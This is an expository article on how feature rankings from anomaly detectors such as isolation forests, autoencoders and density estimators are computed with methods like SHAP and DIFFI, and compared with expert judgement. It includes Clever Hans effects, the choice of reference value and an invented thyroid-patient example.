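# Comparing the feature rankings of anomaly detectors with expert diagnostic judgement

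## What does it mean to compare a detector's reasons with an expert's?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that finds observations which do not fit a normal pattern. Banks use it to pick out suspicious card payments, manufacturers to find damaged parts, and hospitals to flag unusual scans or blood results. An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal data look like and scores how far a new case departs from them. Most detectors are unsupervised, meaning they learn from data without labels for the faulty, fraudulent or diseased cases.

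A doctor or an engineer can tell from a high anomaly score that something is odd, but not what. Researchers have therefore built methods that divide the score among the inputs, so that a user can see, for example, that oil temperature raised it most, followed by vibration. A specialist who knows the machine also has a ranking in mind. Comparing the two rankings is a way to check whether the detector raised the alarm for reasons the specialist would accept.

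### Learning from normal cases

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". To make this precise, the review treats normality as a probability distribution with density p⁺(x). A case x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ.

We rarely know the true density p⁺, so the detector has to estimate it from data, directly or indirectly. The anomaly score rises as the density falls, so a higher score means a more unusual case; a common choice is s(x) = −log p(x). Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold misses fewer real faults but raises more false alarms. Ruff and colleagues think the extra false alarms are acceptable in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where a miss has serious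 consequences, but less so in round-the-clock monitoring, where false alarms accumulate.

Many detectors score cases without directly estimating a density. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives higher scores to cases that take fewer splits to separate from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data, and it gives high scores to the cases it rebuilds badly. Each method has its own working definition of an anomaly, as *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) points out. Two detectors can therefore flag the same case for different reasons.

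Detectors are hard to train on examples of faults, partly because there are few examples. Serious faults and rare diseases seldom occur, labelling them takes an aerospace engineer or a pathologist, and engineers don't wreck turbines to obtain training data. The larger problem is that anything not normal counts as an anomaly, so the known examples never represent the whole class. In *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) likewise describe normal data as plentiful and well defined, and anomalies as few and highly varied. Even the normal data may be contaminated, because a machine can start to wear out unnoticed while engineers are recording what they take to be its healthy behaviour.

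### Why a good test result is not enough

The usual test of a detector is to mix some known anomalies with normal cases and count how many it catches. Suppose a factory does this with forty cracked bearings and the detector flags all forty. That is good evidence that it catches cracked bearings, but very weak evidence that it would catch slipping belts or leaking seals, because the test included none. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) point out that it is hard to think up a set of anomalies that covers every way a case can be anomalous, so a test on a handful of labelled ones can badly overestimate or underestimate a detector. After experiments on industrial images, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that performance on the available test data is an insufficient indicator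 of a detector's quality.

This is why the detector's reasons matter. An engineer has some reason to expect the detector to work on a forty-first bearing if the first forty got high scores because their vibration had risen in the band where cracks show up. But if they got high scores because all forty recordings came from one test rig with a slightly different microphone, the perfect result is no evidence that the detector will work outside that rig.

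Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early twentieth century, is the stock example of right answers reached on the wrong basis. He tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports that the horse read numbers correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% when nobody present knew it. When the horse wore large blinders, he was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. He was responding to a slight jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number.

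Repeating the usual demonstrations would not have exposed Hans, because the questioner normally knew the answer. Pfungst had to vary what the horse could see.

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect is correct output reached by relying on the wrong features, typically spurious ones that correlate with the target in the available data but have no stable connection to it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found an image classifier with excellent test accuracy that recognised horses largely by a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in its data set. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its output changed from car to horse. That classifier was trained on labelled pictures, but Kauffmann and co-workers found the effect in unsupervised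 detectors as well.

### Rankings, and what makes one good

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its input features. Each feature gets one number, and in some methods the numbers add up exactly to the output. Sorting the features by these numbers gives a ranking.

A local ranking covers one case, while a global ranking sums or averages the attributions over many cases, and the two can look very different. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises ships. In one picture the wheelhouse matters most, in another the sails or the bow. Averaged over all the pictures, the most important region is the centre of the image, which is not much help in understanding how the network recognised a particular ship. An expert such as a doctor can also rank what matters in one patient's results or what matters for the disease in general. It would be a mistake to compare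 a detector's local ranking with an expert's global ranking, or the reverse, without noticing the difference.

People often confuse two properties that could make an attribution good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on models that process language, separates them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. To show how much the two can differ, the paper imagines an explanation system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

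Comparing a feature ranking with an expert's ranking measures plausibility. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), language researchers often quantify plausibility in a similar way, by how closely a model's highlights resemble the ones that people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

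A mismatch with the expert does not by itself show where the fault lies. The detector may really depend on odd features, or the attribution method may misrepresent a sensible detector. Li and colleagues give an example from card fraud. The bank wants to find people obtaining goods or money by unethical means. Its detector can find unusually large payments, or payments in places where the customer has never paid before. The attribution method may then indicate that a payment stood out because it happened at midnight. These are three different notions of an anomaly, and they need not coincide.

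Tritscher and colleagues tried to limit this confusion when they tested attribution methods against features that auditing experts had marked as signs of fraud. They used only highly accurate detectors, because a mismatch with a poor detector might not be due to the attribution method. This reduces the confusion but doesn't remove it, since an accurate detector can still be a Clever Hans, right for the wrong reasons. There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats measuring it as an open problem, because researchers have to use indirect tests whose results vary across tasks and models.

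### Unusual is not the same as diagnostic

Even if the attribution is perfectly faithful and the detector has no hidden defect, the detector's ranking may differ from the expert's, because a detector measures how unusual a value is among normal cases, while a diagnostician wants to know what the value indicates. That depends on how common the value is among people with a particular disease compared with people without it.

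For a single input x the contrast fits in two expressions. The detector's quantity is of the form

−log p(x | healthy),

while the weight of evidence for a disease is

log [ p(x | disease) / p(x | healthy) ].

An anomaly detector ranks readings by how surprising they are, while a diagnosis depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a reading is in patients than in healthy people. A reading found in one person in a thousand, among the sick and the healthy alike, is very surprising but leaves the odds of disease unchanged, because its likelihood ratio is 1. A reading found in 10% of healthy people and 60% of patients is hardly surprising, but it multiplies the odds of disease by six. A detector that works as designed would rank the first reading far above the second.

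Laboratory medicine has long dealt with this distinction. The reference interval, the range printed beside a blood result, usually covers the middle 95% of values from healthy people. About 5% of people without disease therefore fall outside it, as Timbrell (2024) notes in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*. The more tests a doctor orders, the more likely it is that at least one comes back abnormal. With six independent tests, the chance for a healthy person is about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

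To diagnose a disease, laboratories need data from people who have it. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* uses this requirement to distinguish decision limits, the cut-off values on which doctors act, from reference intervals. Gounden and Moodley (2025), in *What's in a number*, describe how the limits for diabetes were set. Researchers gave glucose tests to people without diabetic eye disease and followed them for three to eight years to see who developed it. An unsupervised detector resembles a reference interval that covers many measurements at once, and it is not based on any such follow-up.

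A detector may flag a measurement error, or it may flag the most interesting case in the data, such as a cancer patient who survives for a very long time, an example Ruff and colleagues mention. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list intrusion detection systems that rely on rare network addresses and uncommon ports, and so flag traffic that is new but harmless.

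### An invented patient

An example with an invented patient and invented numbers illustrates the difference. A hospital's detector receives six inputs, each expressed in standard deviations from the mean of healthy cases and negative if below it. Real laboratory values are often skewed, so standard deviations are a simplification. An expert in thyroid disease has ranked the inputs by how useful they are for diagnosis.

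| Input | Standard deviations from the healthy mean | Expert's rank |
|---|---|---|
| TSH (thyroid-stimulating hormone) | 3.0 | 1 |
| Free T4 (thyroid hormone) | −2.0 | 2 |
| Cholesterol | 1.5 | 3 |
| Heart rate | −1.0 | 4 |
| Age | 0.5 | 5 |
| Days since the analyser was calibrated | 4.0 | 6 |

The first four values together suggest an underactive thyroid. The gland makes too little T4, so the pituitary gland releases more TSH to stimulate it. The shortage of thyroid hormone slows the heart and can raise cholesterol, and both effects are listed for the condition by MedlinePlus, the health information service of the US National Library of Medicine.

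The top of the expert's ranking follows medical practice. Ambasta, Grenet and colleagues (2025), in *Thyroid testing in primary hypothyroidism*, recommend TSH as the principal test when a doctor suspects that the thyroid gland itself is failing, with free T4 usually confirming the diagnosis. A raised TSH is not proof on its own, however. They cite a study in which 62% of people with a raised value and no symptoms had a normal one at the next test. Age is reasonably ranked fifth, as background information. An underactive thyroid is more common after 60, but TSH also tends to rise with age in the general population, and a difference of half a standard deviation is weak evidence.

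The sixth input, calibration, is an artefact because it describes the analyser and would be the same for every sample run on it that day. It is also the most unusual number in the table. A detector that ranked inputs by their absolute distance from the healthy mean would put calibration first and leave the other five in the expert's order. Nothing in its training data distinguishes physiological measurements from those that describe the analyser.

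Calibration has some bearing on how far to trust the TSH reading. In *The influence of calibration on bias in quality control and patient results*, Boreyko and Ivica (2024) studied a hospital analyser on a 28-day calibration schedule. Just before recalibration, it read about 8% low on control samples and between 3.5% and 5.1% low on samples from five patients. Drift in that direction could not explain this patient's high TSH, because it would have lowered the reading.

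## How is a ranking of features obtained from an anomaly detector?

Some detectors provide a ranking as part of computing the score. Suppose the hospital's detector squares each of the thyroid patient's six deviations from the healthy mean and adds the squares to get a score of 32.5. Each square is one input's contribution to the score, so the inputs can be ranked by their squares.

| Input | Standard deviations from the healthy mean | Squared deviation | Shapley value |
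|---|---|---|---|
| Days since calibration | 4.0 | 16 | 15 |
| TSH | 3.0 | 9 | 8 |
| Free T4 | −2.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Cholesterol | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Heart rate | −1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Total | | 32.5 | 26.5 |

Calibration supplies almost half of the score.

The last column holds Shapley values, which many attribution methods try to estimate when a detector's score is not a simple sum. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it shares out the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the score. With d features, feature i receives

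φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected score when we know only the features in S. Equivalently, a feature's value is the average change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, list the properties that make this division attractive: the values add up to the total, features that contribute equally get equal values, and a feature that contributes nothing gets zero.

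When the score is a sum of squares, each input's Shapley value is its squared deviation minus 1. Inputs are measured in standard deviations from the healthy mean, so before we know a healthy person's value on an input, its expected squared deviation is 1. Learning the patient's calibration figure replaces that 1 with 16, which adds 15 to the expected score regardless of which other inputs we already know. The same calculation applies to the other inputs, and subtracting 1 from each leaves their order unchanged. Heart rate gets zero because its squared deviation equals the healthy average of 1, and age gets a negative value because its squared deviation is smaller. The Shapley values sum to 26.5, the difference between this patient's score and the healthy average of 6.

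Both columns put the artefact first, and both are right about this detector, which really does depend on calibration that much.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest offers no such sum to read off. Each of its trees takes a random sample of n cases, picks a feature and a cut-off at random, and sends every case to one side or the other. It then repeats this on each side until every case is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit. The score of a case x is

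s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)).

Here h(x) is the number of splits between the top of a tree and the leaf where x ends up, and E[h(x)] is its average over all the trees. The constant c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n is roughly the depth of an ordinary case in a tree grown on n cases, with H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For the usual sample of 256 cases, c(n) is about 10.2, so a case with an average depth of 10.2 scores 0.5 and one with an average depth of 4 scores 0.76. If several cases still share a leaf at the depth limit, h(x) usually includes an estimate of the further splits needed to separate them.

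The formula contains no features, so an attribution method has to use the splits. A small tree with four cases, one of them the thyroid patient, and a depth limit of two is enough to show how the methods differ. The top split, on calibration, separates the patient from the other three cases, which puts the patient at depth 1. The next split, on TSH, sends one of those three to the high side and leaves two together on the low side.

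Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020) proposed Depth-based Isolation Forest Feature Importance (DIFFI) in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*. DIFFI treats a feature as important if splits on it isolate anomalies near the top of the tree but do little to isolate normal cases.

1. In each tree, score the cases in the tree's own sample and use a threshold to sort them into predicted anomalies and predicted normal cases.
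2. Give every split an imbalance coefficient, once for the anomalies and once for the normal cases. The coefficient is 0 if all the cases go the same way, 0.5 if they divide as evenly as possible, and 1 if the split separates exactly one case from the rest. Ten cases that divide seven to three get 0.75.
3. Follow each case down to its leaf. At every split on the way, credit the splitting feature with the imbalance coefficient divided by the depth of the leaf.
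4. Divide each feature's total by the number of credits it received, because the forest picks features at random and some turn up more often than others.
5. Divide the result for anomalies by the result for normal cases.

Step 3 uses the depth of the leaf rather than the depth of the split. This gives some credit to a split that looks useless but divides the cases so that the next split can isolate the anomaly.

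Local-DIFFI ranks the features for one flagged case. It omits the imbalance coefficient because a single case cannot be divided evenly or unevenly. Each split on the path gives its feature a credit of 1/h(x) − 1/h_max, where h_max is the depth limit, and the method averages these credits for each feature. In the tiny tree, calibration gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and TSH gets nothing because the patient never reaches its split. In a larger tree, every feature on a short path gets the same credit, including one whose split did nothing to isolate the patient. The method relies on averaging over many trees to correct for this, and because the forest is random, training it again can change the ranking.

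SHAP can explain the same forest with TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the tree structure to calculate exact values quickly. *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions*, by Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues, describes how TreeSHAP handles features that it has to treat as unknown. TreeSHAP takes the patient's branch when a split is on a known feature, but when the feature is unknown it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases in each.

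In the tiny tree, the four cases have depths of 1, 2, 3 and 3, counting one extra split for the two that share a leaf. The expected depth is 2.25 if we know none of the patient's values, 1.75 if we know only TSH, and 1 if we know calibration, with or without TSH. The Shapley values are −1 for calibration and −0.25 for TSH. A negative value means a shorter path and a more anomalous case. TSH now gets some credit even though no split on TSH lies on the patient's path, because a high TSH would lower the expected depth if calibration were unknown.

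It is hard to tell from the tests so far how much this matters in practice. Carletti and colleagues compared Local-DIFFI with SHAP on artificial data with two relevant features and four noise features, and both methods ranked the relevant features first. They also tested both methods on 213 glass samples, described by refractive index and the content of eight elements, with window glass treated as normal and headlamp glass as anomalous. Based on prior knowledge, they expected headlamps to be distinguished by barium, which makes glass heat-resistant, and aluminium, which serves as a reflective coating. Local-DIFFI ranked these two elements highest for the vast majority of headlamps, while SHAP usually ranked barium first and magnesium second. Local-DIFFI was also faster, taking 0.019 seconds per sample compared with 0.109 for SHAP.

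Visser and colleagues repeated the glass test with a differently trained forest. They measured how well each method ranked barium and aluminium above the other features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DIFFI scored 0.81 and SHAP 0.84. They also found magnesium highly important for headlamp glass, so SHAP's apparent mistake may have been due to an incomplete list of correct features.

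The best result in their test, 0.96, came from Shapley interactions, which give separate values to pairs of features. On artificial data, they compared anomalies that either of two features would reveal alone with anomalies that only the combination reveals. DIFFI and SHAP gave similar values in both situations, but the interaction value was negative where the features were redundant and positive where the detector needed both. This matters for the thyroid case because doctors read TSH and free T4 together, and a ranking of single features can't represent a pair.

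*ExIFFI and EIF+* (Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea behind DIFFI to extended isolation forests. Ordinary isolation forests cut along one feature at a time, which can leave regions where obvious anomalies get low scores. Extended forests avoid this by cutting at an angle, so that each split involves several features. The method gives a split more importance the smaller the group in which the case ends up, then multiplies that importance by the size of each feature's component in the direction of the cut. For example, if a split puts the case in a group of 5 out of 100, its importance is 100/5 = 20, and a cut with components of 0.8 on one feature and 0.6 on another gives them 16 and 12. As in DIFFI, the method corrects for how often the random cuts involve each feature, and its global version divides the result for anomalies by the result for normal cases.

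Gangler, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies*, wanted a quantity more directly linked to the score. They record how much each split changes the case's expected depth, and average the changes for each feature. Isolating one case among four takes 2.17 splits on average, so when the calibration split isolates the patient at depth 1, it contributes −1.17. The changes along any path add up to the final depth minus the initial expected depth.

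The method was applied to 2,485 spectra of exploding stars, each with 289 brightness measurements and 289 estimates of their uncertainty. The most anomalous spectrum looks noisy, and a person would probably point to the jagged brightness curve, but the signature showed that the forest had isolated the spectrum by its uncertainty values. An astronomer and the forest could thus both identify the spectrum as noisy, but from different features.

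### Autoencoders

An autoencoder reconstructs each input feature xᵢ as x′ᵢ, and its anomaly score is usually the sum of the squared errors, Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². The obvious way to rank the features is by their individual reconstruction errors. This is the same as the thyroid calculation, with the reconstructed value in place of the healthy mean.

An autoencoder rebuilds each feature from all the inputs, so a large error can appear in a feature that has nothing wrong with it. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, built small networks by hand for data in which X₅ always equals X₁ + X₂. Suppose X₁ is 0.35, X₂ is 0.24, and someone changes X₅ from 0.59 to 0.90. A network that calculates X₅ as X₁ + X₂ rebuilds it as 0.59, so the error correctly appears in X₅. A network that calculates X₁ as X₅ − X₂ rebuilds X₁ as 0.66, so the error appears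 in X₁, even though only X₅ was changed. Both networks reproduce normal records perfectly, so testing them on normal data would not distinguish them.

Antwarg and colleagues start from the reconstruction errors and select the features that together account for most of the total error (80% in their displays). For each of these features, they treat the reconstructed value as a prediction and use SHAP to find which other inputs pushed it away from the true value and which pushed it closer.

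Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers, given to a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses who was recently in a car accident. The drug amount has one of the largest reconstruction errors, because its true value is 1 on the network's scale and the network reconstructs it as 0.01. The man's youth, lack of recorded disease and last prescription five days earlier lowered the reconstructed value, while the accident raised it. Ranking by reconstruction error would direct an investigator to the amount, which may be normal for a painkiller. The SHAP values show what made the amount unusual for this patient, and they also identify the accident as a factor, which may justify the amount.

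On the artificial sums, the method found every related feature for all but seven of 5,000 anomalies. It missed one feature in each of the seven, and enlarging the background set, the sample of cases that SHAP uses for comparison, corrected them all. Antwarg and colleagues also applied SHAP directly to the total error, but this added little because the top features were usually just the ones with the largest reconstruction errors.

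The two-stage method produces a separate list of causes for each badly rebuilt feature, not a single ranking. For some of their tests, Antwarg and colleagues merged the lists by placing each badly rebuilt feature just ahead of the features that explain it. This ordering is a convention, and it affects any comparison with an expert. A fraud investigator who names the five-day gap as the main sign would seem to disagree with a list headed by the drug amount, even though the method identified the gap as a cause.

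### Passing relevance backwards

Kernel density estimators and deep one-class networks are two other common types of detector. A kernel density estimator compares a case with all the training cases. A deep one-class network learns features that place normal cases close to a fixed point, and scores a case by its squared distance from that point.

Kauffmann and colleagues showed that these detectors, and autoencoders too, fit one scheme with up to three layers. The first layer extracts features, the second measures distances and the third pools the distances into a score. Only the deep one-class network needs the feature layer. Only the kernel density estimator needs the pooling layer, where its score is, apart from constants,

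−(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²).

This is a soft minimum of the squared distances from x to the training cases xⱼ. The nearest training cases dominate it, and a larger γ makes them dominate more.

To explain a score, the method divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards from the output. For example, a kernel density estimator with γ = 1 might have only two training cases, at squared distances of 4 and 5 from the flagged case. The pooling layer assigns e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵), or 73%, of the score to the nearer case and 27% to the other. The distance layer then divides each share in proportion to the squared differences on the individual features. If temperature contributes 3 of the 4 units of squared distance for the nearer case and 1 of the 5 for the other, and pressure contributes the rest, temperature receives about 60% of the score and pressure about 40%.

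In a deep one-class network, the procedure must also propagate relevance from the learned features back to the original inputs. At each layer, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to how much they contributed to its activation. For an autoencoder, the procedure treats the reconstructed values as constants, so it ranks features by reconstruction error and would attribute the anomaly to the untouched X₁ in the example above.

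The procedure takes one backward pass and doesn't require testing the detector on invented cases, which makes it practical for images with many thousands of pixels. Kauffmann's team used it on photographs and found detectors responding to the wrong parts of the picture. It requires choosing how each layer divides its relevance, and the results are not always good. Using the settings from Kauffmann's paper, Tritscher and colleagues tested it on the accounting records marked by auditors and on photographs of wire mesh with marked defects. It scored 65 on both, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Multiplying each input by the gradient of the score, a much cruder method, scored 88 on the accounting records and 77 on the photographs.

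### Methods that work with any detector

Even if a detector is a commercial product that reveals only its scores, an engineer can change some of the inputs and see how the score changes. KernelSHAP uses such changes to estimate Shapley values. For 36 features, an exact calculation would need about 69 billion combinations of known and unknown features, so KernelSHAP samples some of them (2,120 by default). It fills in the unknown features with values from the background set, then fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. With 6,435 background cases, explaining one anomaly takes more than 13 million evaluations of the detector.

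Zaccaria, Dandolo and colleagues (2024), in *AcME-AD*, proposed a faster method that changes only one feature at a time. It moves the feature from the lowest to the highest values found in the data, leaves the others as they are, and records the score at each step. The feature's importance is a weighted sum of four quantities:

- how far the score moves between its lowest and highest point (weight 0.3);
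- whether changing the feature can turn an alarm into a normal result, or the reverse (0.3);
- how close the actual score is to the highest score that the feature could produce (0.2);
- how small a change would be enough to switch the result (0.2).

Users can replace these default weights with their own. On satellite data with 36 features, AcME-AD explained ten anomalies in 15 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 686 seconds with the full background set and 172 seconds with a quarter of it. On the glass samples, AcME-AD, KernelSHAP and Local-DIFFI all ranked barium or aluminium first for most headlamps.

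Two of the four quantities depend on the alarm threshold. Suppose the thyroid detector raises an alarm above 20. Moving calibration to the healthy average lowers the score from 32.5 to 16.5 and cancels the alarm. Moving TSH to its healthy average lowers the score only to 23.5, so the alarm remains and only calibration gets points for cancelling it. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 15, no single change cancels the alarm, and every feature gets zero on these two quantities, which carry half of the total weight. Changing the threshold can therefore change the ranking even though every patient's score stays the same.

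### The choice of reference value

A method that hides a feature has to replace it with a reference value, which defines the "normal" against which the method judges the feature. This choice is easy to overlook because the Shapley formula is provably the only division with certain desirable properties. But the proof takes v(S), which depends on the reference value, as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of defining v(S) give such different results that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning. Some give credit to features that the model never uses. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

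The thyroid example shows how much the choice of reference can affect the ranking. So far, the reference has been the healthy population. Suppose the hospital instead compares the patient with a healthy person tested on the same analyser that day, whose other readings are all average. Both have the same calibration figure, so its contribution falls from 16 to 0. TSH contributes 9, free T4 4, cholesterol 2.25, heart rate 1 and age 0.25. This ranking matches the expert's exactly, although the detector has not changed. It is useful for explaining why this patient scored higher than someone else tested that day, but it hides the fact that calibration supplies almost half of the patient's score.

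When features are correlated, the choice of replacement for a hidden reading can greatly change how the anomaly score is divided between them. Suppose two sensors' readings normally have a correlation of 0.9. The first sensor reads exactly its mean, and the second is faulty and reads three standard deviations too high. A detector that uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, gives this pair a score of 47.4. If a hidden reading is replaced with its mean, the faulty sensor gets all 47.4 and the healthy one gets 0. If it is instead replaced with the values that normally accompany the known reading, which is also common, the faulty sensor gets 27.2 and the healthy one 18.2.

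Neither answer is obviously better. The readings are anomalous mainly because they disagree, and the detector cannot determine which sensor is wrong. But a maintenance engineer deciding which sensor to replace would prefer the first answer. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) found a more extreme case in their own model of two dependent sensors. As the fault in the second sensor grew, the probability that a test based on the Shapley value would identify the first sensor as faulty approached one. With a test based on a single term of the Shapley sum, that probability stayed reasonably small.

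Replacing values with averages can also introduce a new anomaly, a problem that matters less when the task is to classify pictures. Replacing part of a photograph of a dog with average colours removes the dog, as intended. When Tritscher and colleagues did the same to a photograph of wire mesh with a bent wire, the defect disappeared but left a blank patch, which is also abnormal in a wire mesh. The same can happen with a table of numbers. If a pump runs either at full speed or not at all, it never runs at its average speed.

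Takeishi and Kawahara suggested calculating a new reference for each case and each set of hidden features. Their method keeps the known features fixed and adjusts the hidden ones to make the anomaly score as low as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the original values. The remaining score must then come from the known features. This avoids the blank patch in principle but does not settle the question of the two sensors. Without the penalty, the method would give the healthy sensor 19.2 and the faulty one 28.2.

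Tritscher and colleagues compared four kinds of reference value, using SHAP throughout and the same detector for each data set. The figures are averages on the scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the marked features.

| Reference value | Accounting fraud | Wire mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar normal case | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Mean of the normal data | 74.4 | 64.5 |
| Zero | 82.1 | 67.8 |
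| Values that minimise the anomaly score | 88.6 | 57.7 |

On the accounting data, agreement with the auditors ranged from little better than chance to very good, depending only on the reference value. Results for individual fraud cases varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 11 to 17 points. Any single figure for the agreement between SHAP and experts therefore partly reflects the choice of reference value, even if the study doesn't mention one.

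Minimising the detector's score worked best on the accounting data and worst on the wire mesh. Tritscher and colleagues could not tell the adjusted photographs from the originals, because the procedure had made tiny changes to the pixels that lowered the score but left the defect in place.

A generative model can avoid such tricks because it learns what plausible data look like independently of the detector. Tritscher's research group applied this idea in a paper on generative inpainting, a technique for filling in missing parts of an image. According to the University of Würzburg's Data Science Chair, the group trained a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to fill in hidden values in tables of network traffic and accounting records. SHAP gave consistently strong explanations for different detectors when it used these values. The approach may be less dependable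 for very unusual cases. Takeishi and Kawahara had earlier doubted that any method could realistically estimate what normally accompanies an anomalous value, since the normal data contain few or no examples of it.

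## How is expert judgement recorded, and how is agreement measured?

In the thyroid example, we took the expert's ranking as given. In practice, researchers have to obtain it from specialists or published guidance. The question they ask determines whether the answer can be compared with a detector's global ranking or its local one.

### Forms of expert judgement

The simplest approach is to ask specialists how much each feature matters in general. In *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, three physicians rated clinical features on a five-point scale, and their average ratings gave the expert ranking. Such a ranking is most naturally compared with a detector's global feature ranking.

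Researchers don't always record expert judgement separately for each patient. In *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023), physicians agreed on one ranking of 18 items of clinical information by relevance to whether rectal cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. The study compared this ranking with a separate model ranking for every patient. If a normally minor item was decisive for one patient, the agreement score would fall, even if the physicians would have ranked that patient's items just as the model did.

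Agreement may depend on whether features are ranked for one patient or for a whole population. In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) trained models on intensive-care records to predict death, then asked five physicians to score 30 diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results from 1 to 5 for clinical relevance. The physicians did not know the models' rankings. Twelve of the features came from one patient's record, and on these the best model's weights had an average correlation of 0.58 with the physicians' scores. The other 18 came from the model's ranking for the whole population, and there the correlations were negative (−0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory results). Rongali and colleagues think this is because many risk factors are rare. A rare, severe disease can dominate one patient's risk but add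 little to a population total, and physicians have no reason to score it lower for being rare. The two sets contained different features and both were small, so rarity may not be the whole explanation.

Experts can instead flag the features that mattered in one case, which gives a local judgement. In *Human readable network troubleshooting based on anomaly detection and feature scoring* (Navarro, Huet and Rossi, 2021), for example, engineers recorded which router measurements were responsible for each network fault. An unflagged feature may still be abnormal, because an engineer may leave out a measurement that was only a consequence of the fault.

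A flag also doesn't show which way a feature influenced the judgement. For *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians judged whether patients were at high or low risk and named the features that had influenced them most. For one patient, five clinicians included the patient's weight in their top three features, as did the model. But most of the clinicians classified the patient as high-risk, while the model correctly classified the patient as low-risk. A comparison of rankings would count this as agreement. The thyroid detector's scores also omit direction, because it squares each deviation. A TSH three standard deviations below the healthy mean would contribute 9 points, the same as one three above, although a low TSH suggests an overactive gland and a high TSH suggests an underactive one.

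On an image, the flags mark a region, such as a tumour outlined by a pathologist or the bent wire in the photographs of wire mesh. Each region belongs to one picture, so it can be compared only with a local attribution. Many attribution methods respond mainly to the edges of a lesion, so an expert who marks the whole lesion will seem to disagree with them about its interior.

Researchers can use published diagnostic criteria without collecting new expert judgements, and the criteria were written independently of the detector's output. They describe a disease in general, but a researcher can turn them into a local judgement by checking which ones a particular patient meets. They usually state which findings count and at what values but don't order them by importance, so they are better for flagging features than for ranking them. They also cover only known diseases, whereas a detector may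 flag a patient for something that no criteria describe.

### How well do experts agree with one another?

Researchers need to measure how well the experts agree with each other before judging a detector, because a correlation of 0.5 between a detector and an expert may be either poor or about as good as another expert would achieve.

A simple model gives an idea of the limit. Suppose each expert's scores combine a view that all the experts share with independent deviations of their own. If two experts' scores have a correlation of r, then a detector that reproduced the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only √r with any one of them. For r = 0.5, that is 0.71. Averaging several experts cancels some of the deviations and raises the limit to

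√[ kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) ]

for k experts, or 0.91 for five experts with r = 0.5. The model treats disagreement as noise, which may be wrong if, say, a cardiologist and a liver specialist disagree because they know different things.

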